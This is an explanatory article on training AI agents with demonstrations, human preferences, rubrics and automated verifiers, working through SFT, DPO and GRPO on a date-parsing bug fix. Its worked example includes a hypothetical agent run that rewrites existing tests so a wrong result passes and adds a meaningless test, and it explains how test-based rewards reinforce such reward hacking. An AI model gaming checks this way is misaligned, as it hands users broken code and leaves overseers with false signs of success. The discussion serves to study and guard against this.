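# Demonstrations, human preferences, rubrics and automated verifiers as training signals for AI agents

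## Four kinds of feedback for training an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, and much of it uses feedback. In a demonstration, an expert does the task and the model learns to imitate the run. For preference feedback, a person compares two of the model's own runs and picks the better one. With a rubric, a person or another model grades a run against written criteria. With an automated verifier, a program checks the result. These four kinds of feedback differ in reliability, in cost and in how easily a model can exploit them.

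### Agents, trajectories and post-training

Definitions of "agent" vary with their purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for AI that plans and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more simply as systems that use language models to interact with tools and environments in pursuit of a goal. The simpler definition suits a discussion of training because the training methods are the same however closely people supervise the agent later. An environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a code repository or a database. A harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating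 the harness and the model together. Training ordinarily changes only the model.

The full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory; "run", "rollout" and "transcript" mean the same thing. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as an alternating sequence, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T), where o₀ is the task, each a is something the model put out and each later o is what the environment sent back. One such output, for instance a tool call, is an action. A stretch of consecutive turns is a segment. (Some authors use "segment" for a piece of text inside a single turn.)

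Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Post-training shifts those probabilities in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in example outputs. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts, gives each one a number called a reward, and makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while post-training needs only moderate computing power but a lot of labour. Much of that labour goes into feedback.

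### One bug fix, four records

Suppose a code repository contains a function that turns text into dates. Users can choose day-first order in the settings, but the function ignores the choice, so someone who types 04/03/2026 for 4 March gets 3 April. An agent receives the bug report and takes six turns:

1. It reads the file that holds the function.
2. It searches the repository for other code that calls the function.
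3. It edits the function to respect the setting.
4. It runs the repository's tests, and one fails: dates written as 2026-03-04 now come out wrong.
5. It edits again, so that the setting affects only dates with slashes.
6. It submits the patch, meaning the set of changes to the code.

Real runs are usually longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of a run, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns. It mentions one software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

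When an engineer fixes a bug herself, the record of her work is a demonstration. It contains the task, her actions and what the tools returned after each one, but no score. Anyone who trains a model on it assumes that her run is worth copying. The run is off-policy because she produced it, rather than the model being trained. The model's own attempts would be on-policy.

A preference needs two runs. Let run A be the agent's six turns above. In run B, the agent fixes the same bug but also rewrites the entire date module. A reviewer reads both and prefers A. The resulting preference pair contains two outputs for one task and a label for the better one, but no reason for the choice and no measure of how much better it was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) stored each comparison as two stretches of behaviour and a weighting over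 them. The winner got all the weight, or each got half if the person judged them equally good. They discarded pairs that the person could not compare. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which can then score any new output.

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one task, usually with weights. For the date bug it might read:

- The function respects the day-first setting for dates with slashes (weight 3).
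- Dates in year-month-day form keep their meaning (weight 3).
- The patch changes only what the fix requires and leaves existing tests alone (weight 2).
- The patch adds a test for a date that is valid in either order (weight 1).

A grader, either a person or a language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet. Run A satisfies everything except the last item and earns 8 of 9 points. Run B also misses the third item and earns 6. The weights follow *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have. Its rubrics for bug fixes have between 13 and 26 items. Dücker and colleagues study investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average, and their median rubric has 104 items.

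An automated verifier produces the shortest record. After the agent submits its fix, a program runs tests that reproduce the bug and older tests that already passed, and records a pass if all of them succeed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, uses this rule. Runs A and B both pass, so the record does not distinguish the tidy fix from the sprawling one.

Any of these judgements can be wrong. A false positive is bad work that the check accepts. For example, if the tests cover only the one date in the bug report, a patch that handles just that date will pass. A false negative is good work that the check rejects. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which a task may ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests look for it at one particular path. False positives matter more once training begins, because reinforcement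 learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. An agent that weakens the failing test, for instance, can pass without fixing the bug. Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better is called reward gaming, or reward hacking.

### Content, source and level

The usual names for these methods mix up three questions: what the feedback contains, who or what produced it, and which part of the run it judges (its granularity). "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" refers to the source, "process reward" to the granularity, and "rubric" to the kind of content. Two surveys keep these questions separate. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts feedback by form and treats source and granularity as separate dimensions, because feedback of the same form can differ greatly in reliability depending on its source. *Sailing AI by the Stars* (Wu, 2025)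 also lists the source and granularity of a reward as separate design choices.

Source needs its own column because preferences can come from a model as well as a person. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on preferences judged by its older model, DeepSeek-V3. The company queried that model four times per pair of answers, shuffled their order to offset any position bias, averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear gap, which left 66,000 pairs. These pairs contain the same kind of information as human comparisons, but their errors come from the judging model, and repeated queries don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

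Feedback from rubrics and tests has two sources, since one party writes the standard and another applies it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, and had a smaller model apply them. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, experts wrote the criteria and practising bankers marked them. Raghavendra and colleagues compared their rubrics with tests that a language model wrote and a program ran. Only the last step of such testing is mechanical, so if the model misread the bug report when writing the tests, the program will consistently apply that mistake.

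Level is the part of the run that a judgement applies to. An outcome reward scores the end result, and a process reward scores steps along the way. In the date example, the tests give one pass to the whole run, including turn 3, where the agent broke a format that had worked. A reviewer could instead mark turn 3 as a faulty action, or judge turns 3 to 5 together as a successful edit-test-repair segment. *HISR* (2026) describes a method that works at the segment level, in which a language model splits each trajectory into one segment per sub-goal and a reward model scores each segment. The choice of level matters more as runs get longer. Zhang notes that when a long run fails and the only feedback is one verdict at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

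What a grader looks at is separate from the level at which it grades, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Raghavendra and colleagues give their model grader only the problem, the rubric and the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway the verdict. A grader with only those inputs could not detect that turn 3 had gone wrong.

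| Feedback | What the record contains | Who or what produces it | Part of the run it usually judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete run to imitate | A person or a stronger model | Every action, by implication |
| Preference | Two outputs and a label for the better one | A person or a model | The whole run; sometimes a segment or an action |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria, each marked met or unmet | A person or a model writes it; a person or a model applies it | The end result or the whole run; some criteria concern single actions |
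| Automated verification | Pass or fail, or a count of checks passed | A person or a model writes the check; a program runs it | The end result; sometimes a single tool call |

The last column describes common practice, but developers can depart from it. For example, a program can check each tool call against the state of the environment, and a person can compare two candidate actions at the same point in a run. Demonstrations differ because nobody judges the individual steps, yet plain imitation trains the agent to copy all of them. The engineer's faulty first edit therefore goes into the training data along with her repair unless someone removes it.

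### Two meanings of "verifier"

Papers on agents use "verifier" to mean different things. Raghavendra and colleagues use it for any procedure that scores a patch, whether that is unit tests, a trained classifier or a language model acting as judge. Dücker and colleagues use it for systems in which a language model decides whether each criterion in a rubric is met, and they contrast these systems with checks that a program can execute. Wu notes that a reward model may also be called a verifier. The term "grader" is no more consistent, since Anthropic uses it for programs as well.

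This loose usage has a mathematical justification. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is formally a rubric with one criterion, since both take an output and return met or unmet. But a test suite returns the same verdict each time it runs on the same code in the same conditions, and its mistakes lie in what its author wrote or left out. A language model applying a rubric can also misread the patch or reach a different verdict on a second try. From here on, an automated verifier is a program that checks a result without judgement, for example by running tests or comparing a database's final state, and a grader is a person or language model that judges.

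### How the four came into use

In deep reinforcement learning, preference learning began with clips of agents playing video games and controlling simulated robots, well before language models could act as agents. Until then, the field had succeeded mostly on tasks with a clear reward, such as a game score. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate or write as a formula. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these answers while the policy trained against it. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

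Researchers applied the method to language models in a simpler setting, where people judged single written replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the order of steps that many developers then followed. A team of 40 contractors at OpenAI wrote demonstrations, and the company fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors next ranked outputs from the resulting model. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's predicted score. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. People preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

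Rewards from programs became prominent in 2024 and 2025. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used it for mathematics and for instructions that a program could check. The model earned a reward only when the check confirmed its answer. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with no demonstrations after pretraining, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the training method, GRPO, the model attempts each question several times (16 in this case), and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. The difference, after scaling, is the attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update.

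Most work has no answer key, so researchers adapted rubrics from educational testing to grade it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used rubrics to evaluate language models and later to train them. In 2025, for example, Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics for medical and scientific questions into rewards for GRPO. Rubrics have since spread to agents that produce spreadsheets, slides and emails, and Dücker and colleagues note that the environments used to evaluate these agents can also be used to train them.

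Developers now combine the four kinds of feedback, partly because a stage that improves one ability can damage another. The largest Tülu 3 model was trained on demonstrations, then preferences, then verifiable rewards. In the preference stage, its score on a test of chat quality rose from 30.4 to 49.8, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 63.4 to 59.9. The last stage raised the mathematics score to 67.3 and the chat score slightly, to 51.4. Each stage started from the model that the previous one had produced, so these scores cannot be used to rank the signals. DeepSeek also combined signals when it trained DeepSeek-R1. The answers of its predecessor, R1-Zero, had been hard to read and had sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations at the start and preference-based rewards near the end. It used the preference-based rewards only in the final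 400 of 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

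## How each kind of feedback becomes a training update

All four kinds of feedback end up adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its token probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, puts the common training methods into a single form. For each token in an output, the method computes the small change in parameters that would make the token more likely (the gradient of its log-probability) and multiplies that change by a number. A positive number makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative number makes it less likely. The method then adds up the results for all the tokens. The training methods differ in the source of the tokens and in how the feedback sets the number.

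### Imitating a demonstration

With a demonstration, the expert wrote the tokens and the number is 1 for each of them. Training software lays out the engineer's session from the date bug as one long sequence of tokens. At each position the model predicts the next token from everything before it in her session. The loss for supervised fine-tuning adds up how far these predictions fell short:

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

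Here yₜ is the token at position t and π is the probability the model gave that token. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the engineer wrote and 0 for the bug report and the tool outputs. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a paper on training a model to use tools on images, has the same formula. No tools run during this kind of training, because the software replays the outputs saved with each demonstration.

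Suppose the engineer's edit contains three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is 2.41. (Software often divides by the number of unmasked tokens, which gives 0.80.) A model that was certain of all three would have a loss of zero. The update pushes up the raw score behind each token with a strength of 1 minus its probability, here 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the least expected token gets the strongest push. The loss is the same whether that token expresses the engineer's key insight, that the setting should affect only dates with slashes, or is just an odd variable name.

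The mask removes tool outputs from the loss, but they stay in the context because the engineer's second command makes sense only after the file she has just read. Reinforcement learning uses the same mask, and *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, gives two reasons for it. Without the mask, training would reward the policy for memorising the rows a query returned, and the update would include tokens the model never chose. Mistakes in the mask are easy to miss. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins fine-tuning.

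Masking is still only a convention, which Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 terminal sessions in which tool output made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model learned only from the actions, while another also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both versions then got the same GRPO training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 4-billion versions were about level after fine-tuning, solving 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks in one attempt. After GRPO, the version that had learned to predict output led by 7.2% to 5.6%. At 8 billion parameters, it did worse on single attempts (11.0% to 12.3%) but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts at each (27.0% to 23.6%). The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so these gaps are only one to three tasks. A larger gap on 225 code-editing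 tasks, 13.9% to 9.7% for the smaller models, strengthens the evidence, but all of it comes from one team and two small models.

### A teacher's score for every token

Imitation trains the model only in situations that the expert got into. If the agent later makes a mistake that the engineer never made, it has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having a stronger model, the teacher, score the student's own run. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, describes the procedure:

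1. The student attempts the task, as it would in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads the finished or partial run and reports what probability it would have given each token. It generates nothing itself, so this takes one pass.
3. The training software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's.
4. The difference becomes that token's advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

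As a formula:

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At turn 3 of the date example, the agent begins a line of code that applies the day-first setting to every date. If the student gave the decisive token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the advantage is log(0.03/0.6), or −3.0, which strongly pushes the student away from that token. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. The advantage, averaged over the student's own outputs, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a standard distance between two distributions that is zero when the student and teacher agree completely. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more generally, with several possible distances. In every version, both models condition on text that the student generated.

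The scores locate mistakes quite well. Thinking Machines shows a run in which the student overlooked that ice cubes melt in a frying pan. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that started the wrong line of reasoning, but barely penalised the wrong final answer because it followed predictably from the earlier text. In the company's version, however, each token's score ignores the token's effect on later steps. A search that the teacher rated as likely but that wasted ten turns would receive no penalty.

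Thinking Machines calls the signal "unhackable" in the limited sense that a small distance always means the teacher would probably behave the same way. If the teacher tended to alter failing tests, the student would learn that habit too. The "expert" here has to be a model, because the method needs a probability for every token, which a human engineer can't supply. Yu and colleagues list several current uses. Qwen3's developers used the method to transfer abilities from large models to small ones, and the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 used it to merge separately trained specialists into one model. In another variant, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees a verified solution. On mathematics, the method has matched reinforcement learning with a fraction of the compute.

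### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference label, such as the reviewer's choice of run A (the tidy fix) over run B (the sprawling one), contains no number. To get from labels to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends on the gap between their scores:

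P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If run A scores 2.1 and run B scores 1.0, the gap of 1.1 means a 75% chance that a reviewer prefers A. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same 75%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding any constant to all the scores for one task leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore shows only how run A ranks against other attempts at the same task, not whether it fixed the bug.

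The reward model learns to assign these scores. It typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss for each pair is −log P(the preferred output wins). With the scores above and a reviewer who chose A, the loss is 0.29, and the update slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the reviewer had chosen B, the loss would be 1.39, and the update would push the scores in the opposite direction, three times as strongly.

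Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

maximise the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The average is over outputs y that the policy itself generates, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. If β = 0.1 and training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce run A, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which lowers run A's value from 2.10 to 1.80. The penalty grows as the policy concentrates further on run A. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

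The usual algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses another trained model to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in an output. A token's advantage depends on how the reward compares with this estimate, called the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* points out two drawbacks of the extra model: it is typically about as large as the policy, and it has difficulty learning accurate estimates for earlier tokens because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

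### Removing the reward model with DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few steps. For any reward, there is an exact formula for the policy π* that best trades reward against drift:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

It takes the starting model's probability for each output, scales it up according to the reward, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible output, which is impractical. But the formula also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

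r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both runs belong to the same task and share the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is a predicted preference that depends only on the policy and the starting model, and the policy can train on the labels directly:

L = −log σ( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. To predict the reviewer's choice with 75% confidence, the expression inside σ has to reach 1.1. With β = 0.1, run A's probability relative to run B's must then grow by a factor of about 60,000. That sounds drastic, but a run's probability is a product over all its tokens. If run A has 2,000 tokens, an average gain of about half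 a percent per token is enough.

The gradient raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with a weight of β times the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong ordering. That probability is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.25 once the policy assigns 0.75 to the correct ordering. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. If the two runs open with identical turns, their gradients on those turns cancel exactly. After the runs diverge, the update raises the probability of everything in run A and lowers that of everything in run B. It therefore makes run A's faulty edit at turn 3 more likely and the repair that fixed the bug in run B less likely.

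For an agent, the tool outputs cancel out of the ratios, because the environment returns them with the same probability whichever model is acting. But the derivation assumes that the policy writes the entire output. If a tool's replies are random, as with a website that changes between visits, no policy can make lucky replies more likely, so the formula for π* no longer holds exactly. This problem doesn't arise in the date example, where the same code always gives the same test results.

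DPO also uses pairs that are fixed before training starts. They are usually sampled from the starting model, so they become less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy changes. A reward model can score new attempts as the policy produces them, although the comparisons it was trained on become outdated in the same way.

### Scoring a rubric

A rubric needs no statistical model of human choice, only a rule for adding up the verdicts. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use a common one, from a medical benchmark named HealthBench:

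r = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Weights can be negative, in which case "met" means that the run did something bad. The highest possible score is 1, but there is no floor at zero. Take a shorter rubric for the date bug:

- The bug is fixed (weight 5).
- The edit stays within the relevant file (weight 3).
- The patch adds a regression test, meaning a test against the bug's return (weight 2).
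- The patch alters existing tests (weight −4).

The positive weights sum to 10. The agent tries to fix the bug four times. Run 1 fixes the function and adds a test to the same file, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0. Run 2 fixes the function but adds no test, so it scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Run 3 edits only the right file and adds a sensible test, but its code still parses 04/03/2026 as 3 April, so it scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Run 4 leaves the function unchanged and rewrites the existing tests so that the wrong date passes. It also adds a test for 04/04/2026, which is the same date in either order. The grader counts that as a regression test because the criterion doesn't specify what the test must catch, so run 4 scores (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2.

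Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing each pitfall as something to avoid, and they divide by the sum of all the weights. With "the patch leaves existing tests unchanged" at +4, the total becomes 14 and the four scores become 1.0, 0.86, 0.64 and 0.14. Run 4 looks less bad on this scale, but the choice makes no difference for GRPO. Each new score is the old one multiplied by 10/14, with 4/14 added, and GRPO's scaling removes both changes.

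They also tried a looser method, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. It produced the best results in their experiments on medicine and science. However, nobody can trace a mark back to particular criteria, whereas the weighted sum shows that run 4 lost its points for altering the tests.

### Four runs under two rewards

An automated verifier returns 1 or 0 instead of a weighted score. Suppose the tests that reproduce the date bug are in the repository, where the agent can edit them, and the verifier runs them as the agent left them. Runs 1 and 2 pass, and run 3 fails. Run 4 passes because the agent changed the tests to expect the wrong date.

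GRPO can turn either kind of reward into an update. Its baseline is the group's own average, so it needs no extra model to estimate expected reward. Each run's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The test rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation, dividing by the group size, is 0.433. The passing runs therefore get 0.25/0.433 = 0.58 and the failing run gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. Software that divides by the group size minus one would give the passing runs 0.5 and the failing run −1.5. The rubric scores have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.455.

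| Run | What the agent did | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Rubric score | Advantage from rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed the bug and added a test | 1 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 2 | Fixed the bug, no new test | 1 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Tried to fix the bug and failed | 0 | −1.73 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Rewrote the tests and left the bug | 1 | 0.58 | −0.2 | −1.59 |

When the tests supply the reward, the update reinforces rewriting the tests as strongly as fixing the bug, and it discourages the honest failure. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the combined update points from the average of the failing runs towards the average of the passing runs, with a strength equal to the group's standard deviation. Run 4 is one of three passing runs here, so it supplies a third of the direction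 in which the policy moves. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automated rewards, make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

The rubric reverses the verdict on run 4, but only because the grader noticed that the tests had been altered. If the grader had missed this and, seeing the tests pass, credited run 4 with fixing the bug, run 4 would have scored 0.7. Its advantage would then have been only −0.28, while the honest run 3 would have dropped to −1.39.

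Partial credit can also reinforce failed attempts. Suppose none of the four attempts had fixed the bug, and three of them resembled run 3. The scores would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, and each of those three would get an advantage of +0.58, because GRPO measures each score only against the group's average. Verma recommends gating combined rewards on correctness, so that the secondary items count only when the main result is right.

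Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when the only reward comes at the end of a run, every token in the run gets the same advantage, including those in faulty edits. Some newer methods compute a separate advantage for each turn. The advantages across a group of runs always sum to zero.

The full GRPO objective surrounds this advantage with two safeguards and an average:

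maximise the average over runs of (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ min( ρₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ), minus β times the drift from π₀

The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the run was sampled. Clipping removes any gain from changing a token's probability too much based on one batch of runs. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.01 brings no further gain past 0.012, while a token that began at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the ratio's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 because the lower limit held back rare tokens and so reduced exploration. The drift penalty is the same idea as in preference training, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far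 from where it began. Plesner and colleagues also trained on rubrics with effectively no penalty.

Both divisions in GRPO have side effects. The first, by the run's length |yᵢ|, spreads the update over more tokens in a longer run, so a failed run of 8,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token of a failed run of 2,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests this helps explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training. *DAPO* instead weights every token in the group equally.

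Dividing by the standard deviation gives some tasks more weight than others, depending on how evenly their attempts split. Dr. GRPO, a variant from the same paper on R1-Zero, omits this step. The division can be especially harmful with rubrics, whose scores may differ very little. If three runs score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, GRPO gives the higher-scoring run an advantage of 1.73, the same size as run 3's negative advantage for failing the tests. Without the division, the advantage would be 0.0075. A grader's mistake on one minor criterion can therefore affect the update as much as a real failure.

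### Why a group with identical rewards teaches nothing

If all four runs earn the same reward, that reward is also the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Only a drift penalty, if there is one, then changes the parameters. This happens whether all four runs succeed or all four fail, because the advantages depend on differences in reward within the group.

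This also lets one kind of gaming persist. Once the agent has learned to rewrite the tests in every attempt, every attempt passes, and the test reward no longer produces an update that would strengthen or weaken the habit.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G independent attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For four attempts at a task with a 75% success rate, that is 32%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call tools and found that up to 80% of tasks gave no learning signal. Larger groups are unanimous less often but require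 more computation. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a task with even odds needs 11 attempts for the average update to reach 95% of its strength in a very large group, while a task that the policy solves 5% of the time needs 69. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than older methods because it judges each attempt only against the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 64 attempts per task.

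Developers have other ways to handle groups of attempts that all get the same result and so provide no training signal. *DAPO* keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results and discards the rest. Adding this step to the method's other changes raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the sequence. *State2State* (2026) uses the same filter for agents but caps the number of extra attempts. For an agent, each discarded group wastes several complete runs with all their tool calls, so Liu and colleagues try to predict which tasks would be discarded. They skip tasks that the model solved in every attempt in the last epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training tasks). This is fairly safe, because across most of training, such tasks stayed fully solved in the next epoch more than 80% of the time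 if they were single-turn and more than 90% if they were multi-turn.

Skipping solved tasks doesn't help when every attempt fails. Verma suggests fine-tuning on demonstrations first, so that some attempts succeed, and then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. A rubric gives partial credit, and four patches that all fail the tests will seldom get identical rubric scores, so GRPO can still compare them. As with the failed fixes above, though, some of the differences it compares have little to do with fixing the bug.

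## What theory says each kind of feedback can convey

Since well before language-model agents existed, theorists have studied how much a piece of feedback reveals about a task, which is a separate question from how training uses that feedback to update an agent.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice. A person picks one option from a set, and tends to pick options that lead to more of what she wants:

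P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in the set

Here r is the reward she has in mind. The grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory, because some feedback, such as pressing a robot's off switch, isn't a trajectory. The number β describes how reliably she picks the best option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when it is large. A learner infers which rewards would make her choice likely.

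In a comparison, the set holds the two runs she was shown, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The set for a demonstration holds every run she could have carried out. With β = 1 and the earlier scores of 2.1 for run A (the tidy fix) and 1.0 for run B (the sprawling one), she again has a 75% probability of picking A from the pair. If she could also have carried out two worthless runs with scores of 0, the probability of her demonstrating A would be 63%.

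Nobody writes down the options behind a demonstration, so the learner has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. Suppose the engineer made a small patch only because she lacked permission to change the rest of the module. A learner that assumes she was free to change it will conclude that she prefers small patches. (Ordinary supervised fine-tuning skips this inference and copies her tokens. Methods that do infer a reward from demonstrations go by the name of inverse reinforcement learning.)

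The formula also covers hand-written rewards. The designer picks one reward function out of many, and the grounding is the behaviour that function would produce. Rubrics and test suites fit this description, so on this view a test suite is evidence of what its author wanted, not a definition of it.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much uncertainty each kind of feedback leaves about the reward function, using the volume of reward functions still consistent with that feedback. They proved that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less uncertainty than unlimited demonstrations. A perfect demonstration shows that one run is better than the alternatives from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank those alternatives. For example, a learner that has seen only ideal bug fixes may be unable to tell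 whether the engineer would prefer a sprawling fix or a rewritten test, but comparing those two directly can show the preference.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the teacher never errs and can compare any two runs, and that feedback is unlimited. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations left the least doubt about the reward, because each one implies that a run is better than many others, while a comparison shows only that it is better than one. This result is probably more relevant than the proof to a developer with a limited budget. How much a comparison reveals also depends on the pair chosen. In another grid world, where touching lava was the worst outcome, the runs in a randomly chosen pair seldom differed in whether they touched it, so many comparisons were uninformative.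 Similarly, comparing two bug fixes that both leave the tests unchanged reveals nothing about how bad it would be to rewrite the tests.

### Counting bits

Information theory offers a cruder measure that needs no model of the person. If a run passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

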